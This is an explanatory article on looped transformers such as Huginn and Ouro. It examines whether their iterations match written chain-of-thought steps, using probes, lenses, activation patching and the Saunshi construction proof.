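# Whether looped-transformer iterations correspond to explicit chain-of-thought steps

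## Looped transformers and written chains of thought

A looped transformer passes its input through the same block of layers several times, reusing the same weights, before it produces an output. In most language models, each layer has its own weights and runs once for each word or word-piece of output. These models can still spend extra computation on a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps as text before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Both methods lengthen the sequence of operations that leads to the answer, and since 2024 some researchers have described the passes of a looped model as hidden counterparts of the written steps. Whether that description fits trained models depends on what their internal states contain.

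### How a transformer produces a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding step replaces each token in the input with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. From then on, the network holds one vector for each token position. The vector at a given position and depth is called the hidden state.

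A layer updates the hidden states at all positions using attention and then a feed-forward network. In the models discussed here, attention lets each position draw information only from itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector, so information can pass through many layers unchanged. After the last layer, the output layer converts the final position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those probabilities.

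Layers run in sequence, which limits how many dependent operations fit into one pass. A network that computes 2*3+1 by multiplying first must have the result 6 in some layer before a later layer can add 1.

### The loop

The usual way to get more depth is to add layers, each with new weights. A looped transformer reuses the ones it has. In general form,

h_(t+1) = f(h_t, x),

where h_t stands for the hidden states at all positions after t passes, f for the shared block and x for the embedded prompt. One complete pass through the block is an iteration, or loop. The ancestor of the design is the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018.

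In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) write k⊗L for a block of k layers applied L times. Its effective depth is k times L, the number of layers applied in sequence, counting repeats. A 4⊗6 model stores the weights of only four layers but has the effective depth of a 24-layer model and does about as much arithmetic. Two natural baselines are a model with the same number of weights but no loop (4⊗1) and one with the same effective depth but no weight sharing (24⊗1).

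On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, Saunshi and colleagues found that a single layer applied once got essentially nothing right, while a single layer looped 12 times reached 99.6 percent accuracy and 12 separate layers reached 100 percent. In language models, adding depth without adding weights seems to help reasoning more than recall. Compared with a 24-layer model, a model with 12 layers looped twice (12⊗2) predicted text somewhat worse and answered fewer factual questions from memory (9.3 against 11.2 percent), but solved more mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3 percent).

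Looping reduces the number of weights a model needs but saves very little else. Each additional loop is a full pass through the shared block, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, and it usually needs its own memory too. Attention uses a key vector and a value vector from every earlier position, which the software stores to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The hidden states entering a layer differ from one loop to the next, so the keys and values differ as well. In a September 2026 explainer, Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice and needs as much key-value storage as a model with 44 separate layers.

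### Huginn and Ouro

Research on this question often uses two families of pretrained models. One is Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained on 800 billion tokens and described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Its prelude P, of two layers, turns the prompt x into a representation e = P(x). A recurrent block R of four layers then loops, starting from a state s_0 of random noise and computing s_i = R(e, s_(i-1)) at each iteration. After r iterations, a coda C, made up of two more layers and the output layer, produces the probabilities p = C(s_r).

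Every iteration therefore receives the prompt again. The block joins e to the current state, maps the double-width result back to the normal width, and then applies its four layers. Geiping and colleagues justify this by analogy with gradient descent, a procedure that finds the minimum of a function by repeated small steps from an arbitrary starting point. Each step has to use the data, because if the data entered only through the starting point, the end point would depend only on where the procedure started. In training, they also drew the number of iterations at random, with a mean of 32 and occasional much larger values, so that users can choose r when they run the model.

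Ouro, from ByteDance and university collaborators, has a simpler design. It loops the whole stack of layers, with no prelude or coda, and receives the embedded prompt only once, as the starting state (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). The researchers began training with eight iterations but cut the number to four after the training loss spiked. After each iteration, the output layer predicts the next token of the text, and a small exit gate estimates whether the model should stop there. All four predictions have the same target token, and training weights their errors by the gate's probabilities.

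| Model | Layers outside the loop | Layers in the block | Iterations | Effective depth | Where the prompt enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 2 + 2 | 4 | 32 (training mean) | 132 | every iteration |
| Ouro-1.4B | none | 24 | 4 | 96 | start only |
| Ouro-2.6B | none | 48 | 4 | 192 | start only |

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Ouro's design a carry loop and Huginn's a re-read loop. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, describe both as a prelude, a recurrent unit and a coda, and distinguish them by when the recurrent unit uses the prompt. Ouro's uses it only at the first step. Its update is h_(t+1) = f(h_t), so later iterations have access only to the prompt information that remains in the hidden states. Huginn's uses the prompt at every step, so it can still recover the prompt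 after overwriting its state.

The table also shows that the number of layers in one iteration varies widely between models. One iteration of Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers, the depth of a sizeable conventional model, while one iteration of Huginn runs four.

### Chain of thought

A language model generates text by a recursion of its own. Given a prompt x, it produces a token y_1. The software appends y_1 to the prompt and runs the model again to get y_2, and so on:

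y_(m+1) = model(x, y_1, …, y_m).

Models generate all text this way. The text is a chain of thought when the tokens before the answer contain intermediate reasoning, as when a model asked for 2*3+1 first writes "2*3 = 6" and then "6+1 = 7". Once the model has written the 6, it can use it as input and add 1 without multiplying again. "Step" is ambiguous because a person would count "2*3 = 6" as one step, but the model takes several tokens to write it. In the theoretical work and the comparison below, each token counts as one step.

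### One iteration beside one written step

Looping a transformer and writing a chain of thought look similar because each repeatedly applies fixed weights to the previous round's output. They differ in what each round changes and what it passes to the next.

An iteration updates the hidden state at every position it processes. When Ouro processes a 500-token prompt, each of its four iterations updates 500 hidden states in parallel. A written step adds one position and leaves the earlier hidden states unchanged, because earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. The difference is smaller during generation, when the keys and values of earlier tokens are cached and only the newest position goes through the loop.

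Each iteration passes its whole hidden state to the next (5,280 numbers per position in Huginn), while a written step passes on only the choice of one token. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, so a token carries at most 16 bits. Geiping and colleagues consider this wasteful, and Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad likewise object that chain of thought forces computation through a discrete channel even where the model only needs to refine an internal representation. But the narrow channel is useful because it commits the model to a definite result in a form that people can read.

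In a written chain of thought, software commonly draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Two runs on one prompt can therefore produce different chains, and an unlucky draw stays in the text for later steps to build on or correct. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness but still reduces the probabilities to a single token. A looped transformer draws no tokens between iterations. Huginn's loop starts from random noise, but its designers chose the architecture and training so that the loop would settle to the same state from any start.

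Written chains of thought and loops also store intermediate results differently. The written 6 stays in the context, where every layer of every later pass can attend to it. In a loop, iteration t+1 receives h_t, plus the prompt in Huginn's case, so an earlier state survives at that position only to the extent that h_t preserves it. Some record remains across positions because each iteration keeps its own keys and values. The second iteration on a new token, for example, attends to the keys and values from the second iteration on earlier tokens.

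Zhu and colleagues tested how much Ouro-1.4B depends on the keys and values stored from each of its four iterations by discarding some of them during generation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, was 78.85 percent with only the fourth iteration's keys and values, compared with 78.92 percent with all four sets. It fell to 18.73 percent with only the first iteration's. Sharing a single set across iterations while the model read the prompt lowered accuracy by more than ten points. New tokens apparently need only the final states of earlier generated tokens, whereas later steps in a written chain of thought depend on the intermediate results.

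A written step also takes much more computation than a loop iteration, because each new token requires a complete forward pass. In Huginn at 32 iterations, that pass runs 132 layers. A model can use both looping and a written chain of thought, since a looped language model runs its iterations for every token it generates, including those in the chain. Zhu and colleagues built such a model, Ouro-Thinking, by fine-tuning Ouro on about 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code. At four iterations per token, a 1,000-token chain from this model takes 4,000 passes through the block.

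Both kinds of computation affect its scores. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, the 1.4B version solved 71.55 percent with four iterations per token and 2.22 percent with one. A model trained to use four passes may fail when stopped after the first, so the drop does not establish what the later iterations do. Raschka applies the same point to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which writes out its reasoning and, according to press reports that OpenAI has not confirmed, also loops.

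To test whether loops serve the same function as written reasoning steps, an experimenter has to keep the model from writing any. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore instructed Huginn to return only the final answer and showed it four solved examples without reasoning.

### The claim that loops are latent thoughts

The identification of loops with reasoning steps goes back to Saunshi and colleagues. They had trained language models of the form 4⊗L, with L from 1 to 12, and found that accuracy followed a simple rule,

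accuracy = α log(D) + β,

where D is the effective depth and α measures how much depth helps on a given group of tasks. They fitted the same rule to models that gained depth through fresh layers. On small tests of pure reasoning, such as tracing a value through a series of variable assignments, α was 1.19 times as large for loops as for fresh layers.

Accuracy also rises as models write longer chains of thought. Saunshi and colleagues proposed that this similarity arises because chain of thought is "essentially a looped model that generates 1 thought token in each iteration". On this view, a looped transformer is more general because it can produce several "latent thoughts" per iteration, at different positions in parallel. To support this, they proved that a looped model with m loops can reproduce m written steps of another model.

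The part about chain of thought is hard to dispute, since it restates the recursion that defines written generation. Accuracy curves are weak evidence for the part about latent thoughts, which is a claim about what a looped model's hidden states contain. Extra depth could improve accuracy without any single iteration ending in a state that a person would recognise as a step of the solution.

Zhu and colleagues describe a looped model both as a deep transformer whose layers share weights and as a model whose hidden states "form a latent chain of thought that progressively refines the representation". The second description combines two ideas that Lu and colleagues separate when they ask whether Huginn's gains come from gradual refinement or from structured, step-by-step reasoning. For 2*3+1, step-by-step reasoning would put the 6 into the hidden state at an earlier iteration than the 7, whereas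 refinement would produce a rough estimate of 7 early on and improve it with each pass.

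## What it could mean for an iteration to match a reasoning step

A network can reach the right answer to (2*3)+1 through stepwise reasoning or refinement, but it can also recall the answer from memory, or represent the intermediate value 6 without using it to get the answer. People who write that loops "correspond to" reasoning steps rarely say which of these cases they mean to exclude. The phrase could mean at least five different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

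### Five claims

Suppose a looped model has the state h_t after iteration t, and another model writes the steps y_1, y_2, …, y_m, ending with the answer. The subresults are the intermediate values in a step-by-step solution. The example has one subresult, 6, before the answer 7.

1. *Same output.* For every problem in a given class, the looped model's final answer equals the answer of the model that writes steps.
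2. *Step alignment.* One fixed decoder D recovers written step t from the state after iteration t, so that D(h_t) = y_t for every t.
3. *Ordered subresults.* Subresults become readable in the order of the solution, at whatever rate. If τ_j is the first depth at which a decoder can read subresult j, then τ_1 < τ_2 < τ_3, and so on.
4. *Causal use.* Later computation uses the subresults, so changing one changes what follows. With 4 in place of 6, the network in the example would answer 5.
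5. *Same chain.* The subresults in the loop match those that the same model would write in a chain of thought.

The same-output claim restricts only the final state. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) classifies Saunshi and colleagues' theorem about m loops and m written steps as a same-output claim, because the theorem concerns the output after the final loop.

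Step alignment is closest to what people usually mean when they call each loop a hidden reasoning step. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of it on small models that follow links from node to node, by checking whether the node h links along the path becomes readable at iteration h.

### Four imagined networks

Imagine four looped networks that all answer 7.

- The stepwise network has 6 in its state after iteration 1, and adds 1 to it in iteration 2.
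- The refining network gives 7 a probability of 40 percent after iteration 1, 70 percent after iteration 2 and 95 percent after iteration 3. It never forms a 6.
- The recall network retrieves 7 from its weights in iteration 1, and later iterations leave it unchanged.
- The idle-6 network forms a 6 in iteration 1, but in iteration 2 it retrieves 7 directly from the prompt. No later layer reads the 6.

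Experimenters could examine these networks with a lens, a probe or a patch. A lens turns an intermediate hidden state into scores over the vocabulary, often by applying the model's own output layer early. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity, such as the product 2*3, from hidden states. A patch replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another run, and the model then finishes its computation.

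The patch takes the product from a run on (2*2)+3, where the subresult is 4 and the answer is also 7. If a network adds 1 to whatever product it holds, the patched run gives 5, which is the answer to neither prompt. Merin (2026) used such pairs in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* because a finished answer carried over from the other run could not produce the predicted value.

| Network | Lens after iterations 1, 2 and 3 | Probe for the product after iteration 1 | Answer after the patch |
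|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 6, 7, 7 | finds 6 | 5 |
| Refining | 7 with rising probability | finds nothing | 7 |
| Recall | 7 with high probability throughout | finds nothing | 7 |
| Idle-6 | 6, 7, 7 | finds 6 | 7 |

Even when the tests are ideal, the lens and the probe give the same results for the stepwise network and the idle-6 network, and the patch gives the same result for the idle-6 network and the two networks that never form a 6.

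A single short sum also makes it hard to distinguish recall from fast stepwise computation, since a loop with enough layers could multiply and add within one iteration. Longer problems make the two easier to tell apart. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure the first loop at which a model's decoded output reaches its final value and stays there. If this number does not grow with problem length, the model is using a shortcut or pure refinement, but if it grows in proportion to length, the model is working through the problem serially.

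### Which claims imply which

Agreement on the answer does not imply any of the other claims. When the comparison model writes 6 and then 7, the same-output claim is true of all four networks, but it is the only claim that is true of the refining and recall networks.

Step alignment implies ordered subresults if each written step states one new subresult and the same decoder D is used to test both claims. The implication can fail if the decoders differ. For example, a network could compute 6 and 7 together in iteration 1, then move them, one per iteration, into the part of the state that D reads. D would recover each value at the iteration matching its written step, but another decoder would recover both after iteration 1. Step alignment also implies the same output only if the model's own output layer gives the same result as D for the last step.

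A looped model can produce intermediate results in the same order as a written chain of thought without each loop matching one step, because a loop may complete several steps. Zhang and colleagues trained small looped models to compute the running products of a list of permutations. When the models were trained with as many loops as the list had elements, each loop computed the product for one more position. With half as many loops, each loop computed two more. The products appeared in order in both cases, but in the second case the state after loop t corresponded to step 2t of the written solution.

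Order can also hold for only part of a solution. The same question applies to CODI, a non-looped model that learns to produce a few vectors in place of written steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found that CODI formed all the subresults of two- and three-step arithmetic problems. On longer problems, only the last one or two subresults were reliably readable.

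The idle-6 network shows that subresults can be ordered and aligned without having any causal use. Subresults can also appear out of order and still affect the answer. Suppose a network makes a quick guess of 7, then computes 6 and derives its final answer from the 6. A probe would find 7 before 6, yet changing the 6 would change the answer. Even a network that uses its subresults might give the wrong output, for example by computing 6 and then adding 1 incorrectly.

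Whether the loop and the chain contain the same subresults is another separate question. A network that internally computes 6 and then uses it to get 7 might write "2*4 = 8, 8-1 = 7" when asked to show its work, so the 6 it used does not appear in the chain. The idle-6 network might write "2*3 = 6, 6+1 = 7", which matches its readable states exactly even though the 6 did not contribute to its direct answer.

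A model may also reach an answer by several internal routes and write down only one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for the square root of 144, which might simultaneously recall that 12*12 = 144, run a square-root procedure and match similar problems from training. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as a relation between how information moves through a model's internal states and how the text gradually expresses it. Testing the same-chain claim requires data on both. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gather such data by intervening on individual latent steps in CODI and a similar model, Coconut, and comparing the spread of the effects with the corresponding pattern in written chains.

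### When a probe does the arithmetic

A probe can output 6 even if the network never computed it. If the state after iteration 1 contains copies of 2 and 3, a probe with a hidden layer can learn to multiply them. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a state preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

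They addressed this by training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word has a randomly chosen label. The gap between real and control accuracy is the probe's selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The hidden layer therefore made the probe much better at memorising but hardly improved its tagging. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy to 80.6 percent, while accuracy on the real labels barely changed, at 97.2 percent.

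Sesodia and colleagues use a similar control. They fit a second probe to shuffled labels and call a node readable only where the real probe's accuracy is at least 0.5 higher. They also test the probe on permutations it did not see in training. In the arithmetic example, holding out 2*3 would prevent a probe from memorising that this pair goes with 6.

Neither control excludes a probe that has learned to multiply. Such a probe would do well on unseen products and badly on shuffled labels, just like a probe that reads a product the network has computed. Restricting the probe to a linear map helps, because a linear map can add separate contributions from a copied 2 and a copied 3 but cannot multiply them in general. Merin measures how well a linear probe predicts the value from perfect copies of the inputs alone, and uses this accuracy as a baseline called the copy ceiling. Only accuracy above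 that ceiling suggests that the network has combined the inputs.

A network might still mix its inputs in a general way that makes many combinations readable at once, so Merin's next check changes the operation. If the prompt becomes (2+3)+1, the readable value should switch from 6 to 5 in a network that computes the subresult, whereas a general mixture of 2 and 3 may make both values readable under either prompt. The first version of this check compared probe accuracies, and it failed on a case where the model was about to write the value. Even random functions of the two inputs were readable there with 99 to 100 percent accuracy, so the correct value could not score noticeably higher. Merin then compared how much of the variation in the states each candidate value explains.

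### When a lens misses a subresult

Lenses that apply only the model's own layers have no trainable parts, so they cannot learn to multiply. The logit lens uses only the final normalisation and output layer. For Huginn, the coda lens runs the coda first. Either lens may miss a 6 that the network stores in a form suited to its next iteration rather than to output. The stepwise network would then look more like a slow version of the recall network.

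Lu and colleagues encountered this dependence on the decoder in Huginn while looking for intermediate results that appear before the final answer in arithmetic problems. The logit lens decoded the output of the recurrent block's last layer into words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same states into digits.

A tuned lens tries to solve the problem by fitting a linear map at each depth before applying the output layer. Massoli and colleagues trained small looped models to memorise invented biographies, with feedback only on the final loop's output. After the first loop, the models' own output layer predicted the stored facts between 1.2 and 94.1 bits worse than uniform guessing. With a tuned lens, predictions from the same states ranged from 0.6 bits worse than guessing to 5.3 bits better. But a tuned lens uses a different map at each depth, whereas step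 alignment calls for a single fixed decoder. The lens also adds trainable capacity, so Massoli and colleagues repeated the analysis with more restricted maps and tested them on people whose facts were not used to fit the lens.

A probe can also miss a value that the model encodes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did poorly at reading arithmetic results from a model's states, but several other kinds of probe succeeded, including a circular probe, which looks for a number encoded as an angle.

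A probe can miss even a simple copied digit. Merin gave Ouro-1.4B prompts that differed only in one digit of the question. A probe that used the differences between the model's states at the last prompt token identified the digit with 92 to 97 percent accuracy. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time and was tested on kinds of problem it was not trained on, reached 15 to 23 percent. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a subresult is absent. The first method also recovered a colour word from an irrelevant sentence almost perfectly, so the presence of a value at that position does not suggest that the model needs it.

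### Patching and its controls

Patching can test directly for causal use, but the direction of the patch matters. Putting the 6 from (2*3)+1 into a run on (2*2)+1 tests whether the 6 is sufficient to produce 7. Putting the 4 from (2*2)+1 into a run on (2*3)+1 tests whether the original 6 was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) emphasises that the two tests are not symmetric. A network that computes 7 from 6 but also recalls 7 as a backup could pass the first test and fail the second. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of prompts and measures can also change the conclusions, and that some ways of corrupting a prompt may push a model into unnatural behaviour.

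Experimenters must also choose how much of the state to replace. A whole-state patch copies everything, including a guess at the answer. In the refining network, a whole-state patch from (2*2)+1 could change the answer from 7 to 5 even though the state doesn't encode a product in either run. Replacing only the part that encodes the product avoids this, provided the experimenter has identified the right part.

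A patch may work by changing copied inputs rather than the subresult. Merin gave the ordinary language model Qwen2.5-7B two-step sums and tested the position where it had just read the second operand of the first step. Replacing the directions that encode the copied operand changed the subresult the model later wrote in 96 percent of pairs, the same share as replacing the whole state. Replacing the subresult's directions, with the copy removed, changed it in only 2 percent.

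Any sufficiently large disturbance can change an answer, so experimenters also replace a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, ideally making a change of the same size. When Massoli and colleagues did this at the first iteration of one multi-hop model, the random patch alone redirected 51 percent of answers to the target. They also patched in the same subresult from a run that had computed it differently. For (2*3)+1, that could be the 6 from (1*6)+2, which should leave the answer at 7.

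Even a patch that outperforms patches along random directions can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when a direction combines two components. One varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but normally stays constant. If the unused 6 in the idle-6 network were the disconnected component, moving along the combined direction to change it would also activate the dormant component and change the answer, so the network would appear to use the 6.

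Removing the disconnected component and repeating the patch reveals the illusion, as does patching the whole state, which leaves the dormant component at its usual value. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from the earlier work in which patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8 percent. Some researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful, but the effects do not show what happens in an unpatched run.

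Flexible decoders are a problem for interventions as well as for probes. A common test of whether a network implements an algorithm is to change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network and compare the outputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is a map between states and variables that makes the network pass this test. Their non-linear maps reached 100 percent agreement on a grammatical task with language models with random weights. Researchers who claim that a network causally uses a variable therefore have to limit the maps they allow. Most use linear maps, which avoids this result but assumes that networks encode their variables linearly.

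Real networks contain values like the idle 6, even with the controls in place. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used synthetic tests to show that probes can extract properties irrelevant to a network's task. Merin found a case in Qwen2.5-7B by asking it for the capital of the country containing a given city. At the last token of the prompt, the country, which the prompt did not name, was readable with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 onwards, yet replacing the whole state there had no effect through layer 20. At the city's own token, replacing the whole state in layers 4 to 12 changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84 percent of prompts.

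Liang and Pan found a similar split over time in CODI. On two-step problems, the subresult remained readable at all six latent positions. Restoring the correct state at the first position rescued about 80 percent of corrupted runs. Restoring it at the second rescued about 70 percent (in the earlier layers), and restoring it at later positions rescued none. So even if a patch has no effect at one position or iteration, the model may still use the same value at another.

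## The proof that m loops can reproduce m written steps

Saunshi and colleagues proved their theorem about loops and written steps by describing a looped model part by part, so a reader can check what each loop does as well as the final output.

### The theorem

The proof starts from an untied transformer with k layers that always picks the most probable next token. (Saunshi and colleagues write L for the number of layers, but here L is a number of loops.) Let TF(v) be the token it picks after a prompt v = v_1, …, v_n. Appending each new token to the prompt gives

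TF^1(v) = TF(v) and TF^m(v) = TF^(m−1)(v, TF(v)),

so TF^m(v) is the m-th token the model writes. For a fixed prompt length n and a fixed number of steps m, the theorem guarantees a looped transformer with

TF^m(v) = Loop_m(v, #, …, #)

for every prompt of n tokens. On the right-hand side, m copies of a dummy token # follow the prompt, and the looped model runs its block m times before the output layer reads the last position.

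The block has k + c layers, where c is a constant that does not depend on k, n or m. The looped model also needs a constant number of extra attention heads, and its hidden state widens with the logarithm of n + m. The appendix restates the theorem with only a constant number of extra dimensions, but its proof adds 3s numbers at each position, with s = ⌊log_2(n+m) + 1⌋, so the logarithmic version is the reliable one. For example, a 500-token prompt with 1,000 written steps needs 33 extra numbers per position.

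The theorem does not cover chains sampled at random, because the original model always takes the most probable token. This restriction can matter. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, random decoding gives written chains an advantage over latent computation in approximate counting and sampling.

### Inside one loop

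Every loop uses the same weights but has to fill in a different position. To keep track, the model stores three binary numbers alongside the token's embedding at every position i: the position's own number, its left neighbour's number, and a counter that starts at n and goes up by 1 in each loop.

Loop t first runs the k original layers at all n + m positions, producing at each position the hidden state from which the original model would predict the next token.

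A feed-forward network then imitates the two things that happen between written steps, picking a token and embedding it again. If x_i is the score of vocabulary item i, the network computes

g_i = (1/δ) · relu(δ − Σ_(j≠i) relu(x_j − x_i)),

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0 and δ is the smallest gap between two different numbers at the model's precision. For the top-scoring token, every term in the sum is 0, so g_i = 1. For any other token, the sum is at least δ, so g_i = 0. The network then outputs the embedding of the token that got the 1. Two tokens tied for first place would both get a 1, so the proof assumes a unique winner.

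This network needs a unit for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The theorem treats vocabulary size as a constant, but with Huginn's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the construction as written would use about 4.3 billion units, more than the number of weights in Huginn.

Next, an attention head gives position i the embedding that position i − 1 has just produced, except that position 1 copies its own. The head uses the left neighbour's position number as its query and each position's own number as its key. Only one position matches, and at finite precision the attention weight on all the others rounds to zero.

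Finally, a mask decides which positions keep their new contents:

state_i = M · new_i + (1 − M) · old_i, with M = 1 if i ≥ n + t and M = 0 otherwise.

At the start of loop t, the counter equals n + t − 1, so the model can compute M by checking whether i is greater than the counter. Wherever M is 0, the model resets the position to the embedding it had at the start of the loop.

In loop t, the mask in the paper's appendix lets position n + t and every position after it change, although the sketch in the main text calls this step "Masking all-but-one", which suggests that only one position changes. Only the change at position n + t matters, because a later loop overwrites each of the later positions with a value that does not depend on what was there before.

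The theorem fixes the prompt length because the counter's starting value, n, is part of the weights. A model built for three prompt tokens would overwrite the fourth token of a longer prompt in its first loop.

### Three prompt tokens and two written steps

Suppose the prompt is three number tokens, 2, 3 and 1. The original model multiplies the first two and writes the product, 6, then adds the third number and writes the sum, 7, so n = 3 and m = 2. The looped model receives five tokens. In the table, each number stands for that token's embedding, and the letters a to e stand for whatever the original model would predict at positions where its prediction doesn't matter.

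| Stage | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 3 | 1 | # | # |
| Loop 1, predicted next token | a | b | 6 | c | d |
| Loop 1, after the shift | a | a | b | 6 | c |
| Loop 1, after the mask (4 and 5 open) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | c |
| Loop 2, predicted next token | a | b | 6 | 7 | e |
| Loop 2, after the shift | a | a | b | 6 | 7 |
| Loop 2, after the mask (5 open) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

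In the first loop, position 3 has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts 6 there. The shift moves the 6 to position 4, and the mask keeps it there. Position 5 receives c, the model's prediction after a dummy token.

In the second loop, position 4 has access to 2, 3, 1 and 6, the same tokens the original model would have in its context after writing its first token. It therefore predicts 7, which the shift moves to position 5. The stray c does not affect this prediction, because position 4 cannot attend to later positions. Position 3 also predicts 6 again, but position 4 is now closed and keeps its 6. The output layer reads position 5 and returns 7.

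### Which of the five claims the proof supports

The theorem is only about outputs, so it establishes just the first of the five claims, but the model constructed in the proof satisfies more of them. After loop t, the t-th written token is at position n + t, and the counter stored in the state also equals n + t. A single fixed decoder can therefore use the counter to find the position and read the token, which is step alignment. If the written tokens give the subresults in order, the loops also produce them in order.

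Whether the second loop uses the first loop's result depends on whether the original model uses the step it has written. If an experimenter replaced the 6 at position 4 with a 4 after the first loop, the second loop would compute whatever the original model writes after 2, 3, 1, 4. If the original model adds 1 to the product it has written, that is 5. But if it computes 7 from the prompt without using the written 6, the looped copy doesn't use the 6 either.

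The theorem has no bearing on the fifth claim, because the chain that the loops reproduce belongs to a different model.

The looped model's design creates all of this alignment between loops and written steps. The model contains the original model's layers, plus added parts that make it select and store one token after every pass. Each token counts as a step, so a chain that writes "2*3 = 6" in five tokens takes five loops, and only the last loop produces a subresult.

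The construction relies heavily on the dummy tokens, which give the loop somewhere to write. In the example, position 3 cannot hold the 6 because the second loop still needs the 1 stored there. The construction therefore stores its steps side by side in a hidden scratchpad, whereas "latent thought" tends to suggest a single state that develops from loop to loop. Each entry is also the embedding of one vocabulary item, so a hidden step can carry no more information than a written token. Unlike in Ouro, the prompt positions return to their original embeddings after each loop.

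The scratchpad also requires a lot of computation. For a 500-token prompt and 1,000 steps, the looped model runs its block 1,000 times at 1,500 positions, which makes 1.5 million position updates. The original model makes 1,499 if its keys and values are cached. Recomputing the earlier positions has some use, because the prediction due in each loop attends to them, but the loop still discards every new output except one.

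The mask also disables the parallel latent thoughts that Saunshi and colleagues think could make loops more powerful than written steps. The proof shows that m loops can reproduce m written steps, but it doesn't cover problems that can be solved with far fewer loops than written steps.

### Loops that run a program

Researchers built looped transformers by hand to follow chosen procedures before they compared loops with chain of thought. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) designed one that works like a simple processor. Its input sequence holds a program, a memory and a scratchpad. Each pass through the network updates the whole sequence, which becomes the input to the next pass.

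The programs use a single instruction called SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses a, b and c:

mem[b] = mem[b] − mem[a]; if mem[b] ≤ 0, go to instruction c, otherwise go to the next instruction.

Any computation can be written as a sequence of such instructions, given enough memory. The network has nine layers with two attention heads each. Early layers look up the current instruction and fetch the two values from memory, middle layers subtract and write the result back, and the last layers compute which instruction comes next. Each loop executes one instruction, so a longer program needs more loops but no more layers. Giannou and colleagues also built looped networks with 13 layers or fewer that invert matrices and train a small neural network by gradient descent.

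In this design, a loop corresponds to one processor instruction, which is much smaller than a step in a written solution. SUBLEQ cannot multiply, so a program for 2*3+1 has to build up the 6 by repeated subtraction over several loops. The designer also chooses how much work each loop does. *ALTA* (2024), which presents a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, gives a version that needs three layers per instruction, so a nine-layer block could execute three instructions in one loop. This version also lets a program modify its own instructions while running, which the original did not allow.

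### From existence to training

Giannou and colleagues suggest that large language models might contain similar subroutines, but they urge caution because their way of setting weights has nothing in common with how developers train real models. The same caution applies to the theorem about written steps. Both results show that suitable weights exist for a looped transformer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors, which may be possible without a counter, a mask or any stored steps.

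There are also existence proofs for the rival accounts. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer, looped enough times, can reproduce any untied transformer with bounded activations. The layer contains all the original layers side by side, and a depth counter switches on the right one in each loop. If the original transformer recalls its answers from memory or refines a guess from layer to layer, so does the looped copy. So the proof that loops can carry out written steps is no evidence that they do so in a particular model, because loops can also do these other things.

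Weights that exist in principle can still be hard to find by training, as one attempt to train a looped computer suggests. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of the SUBLEQ construction, wanted to know whether training could find such weights. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, he recounts that a student in his group trained a small transformer on pairs of machine states from before and after a single instruction. The attempt failed, and the group moved on within a couple of weeks. Much later, he gave the problem to two AI coding agents, and their first attempts at ordinary training also failed.

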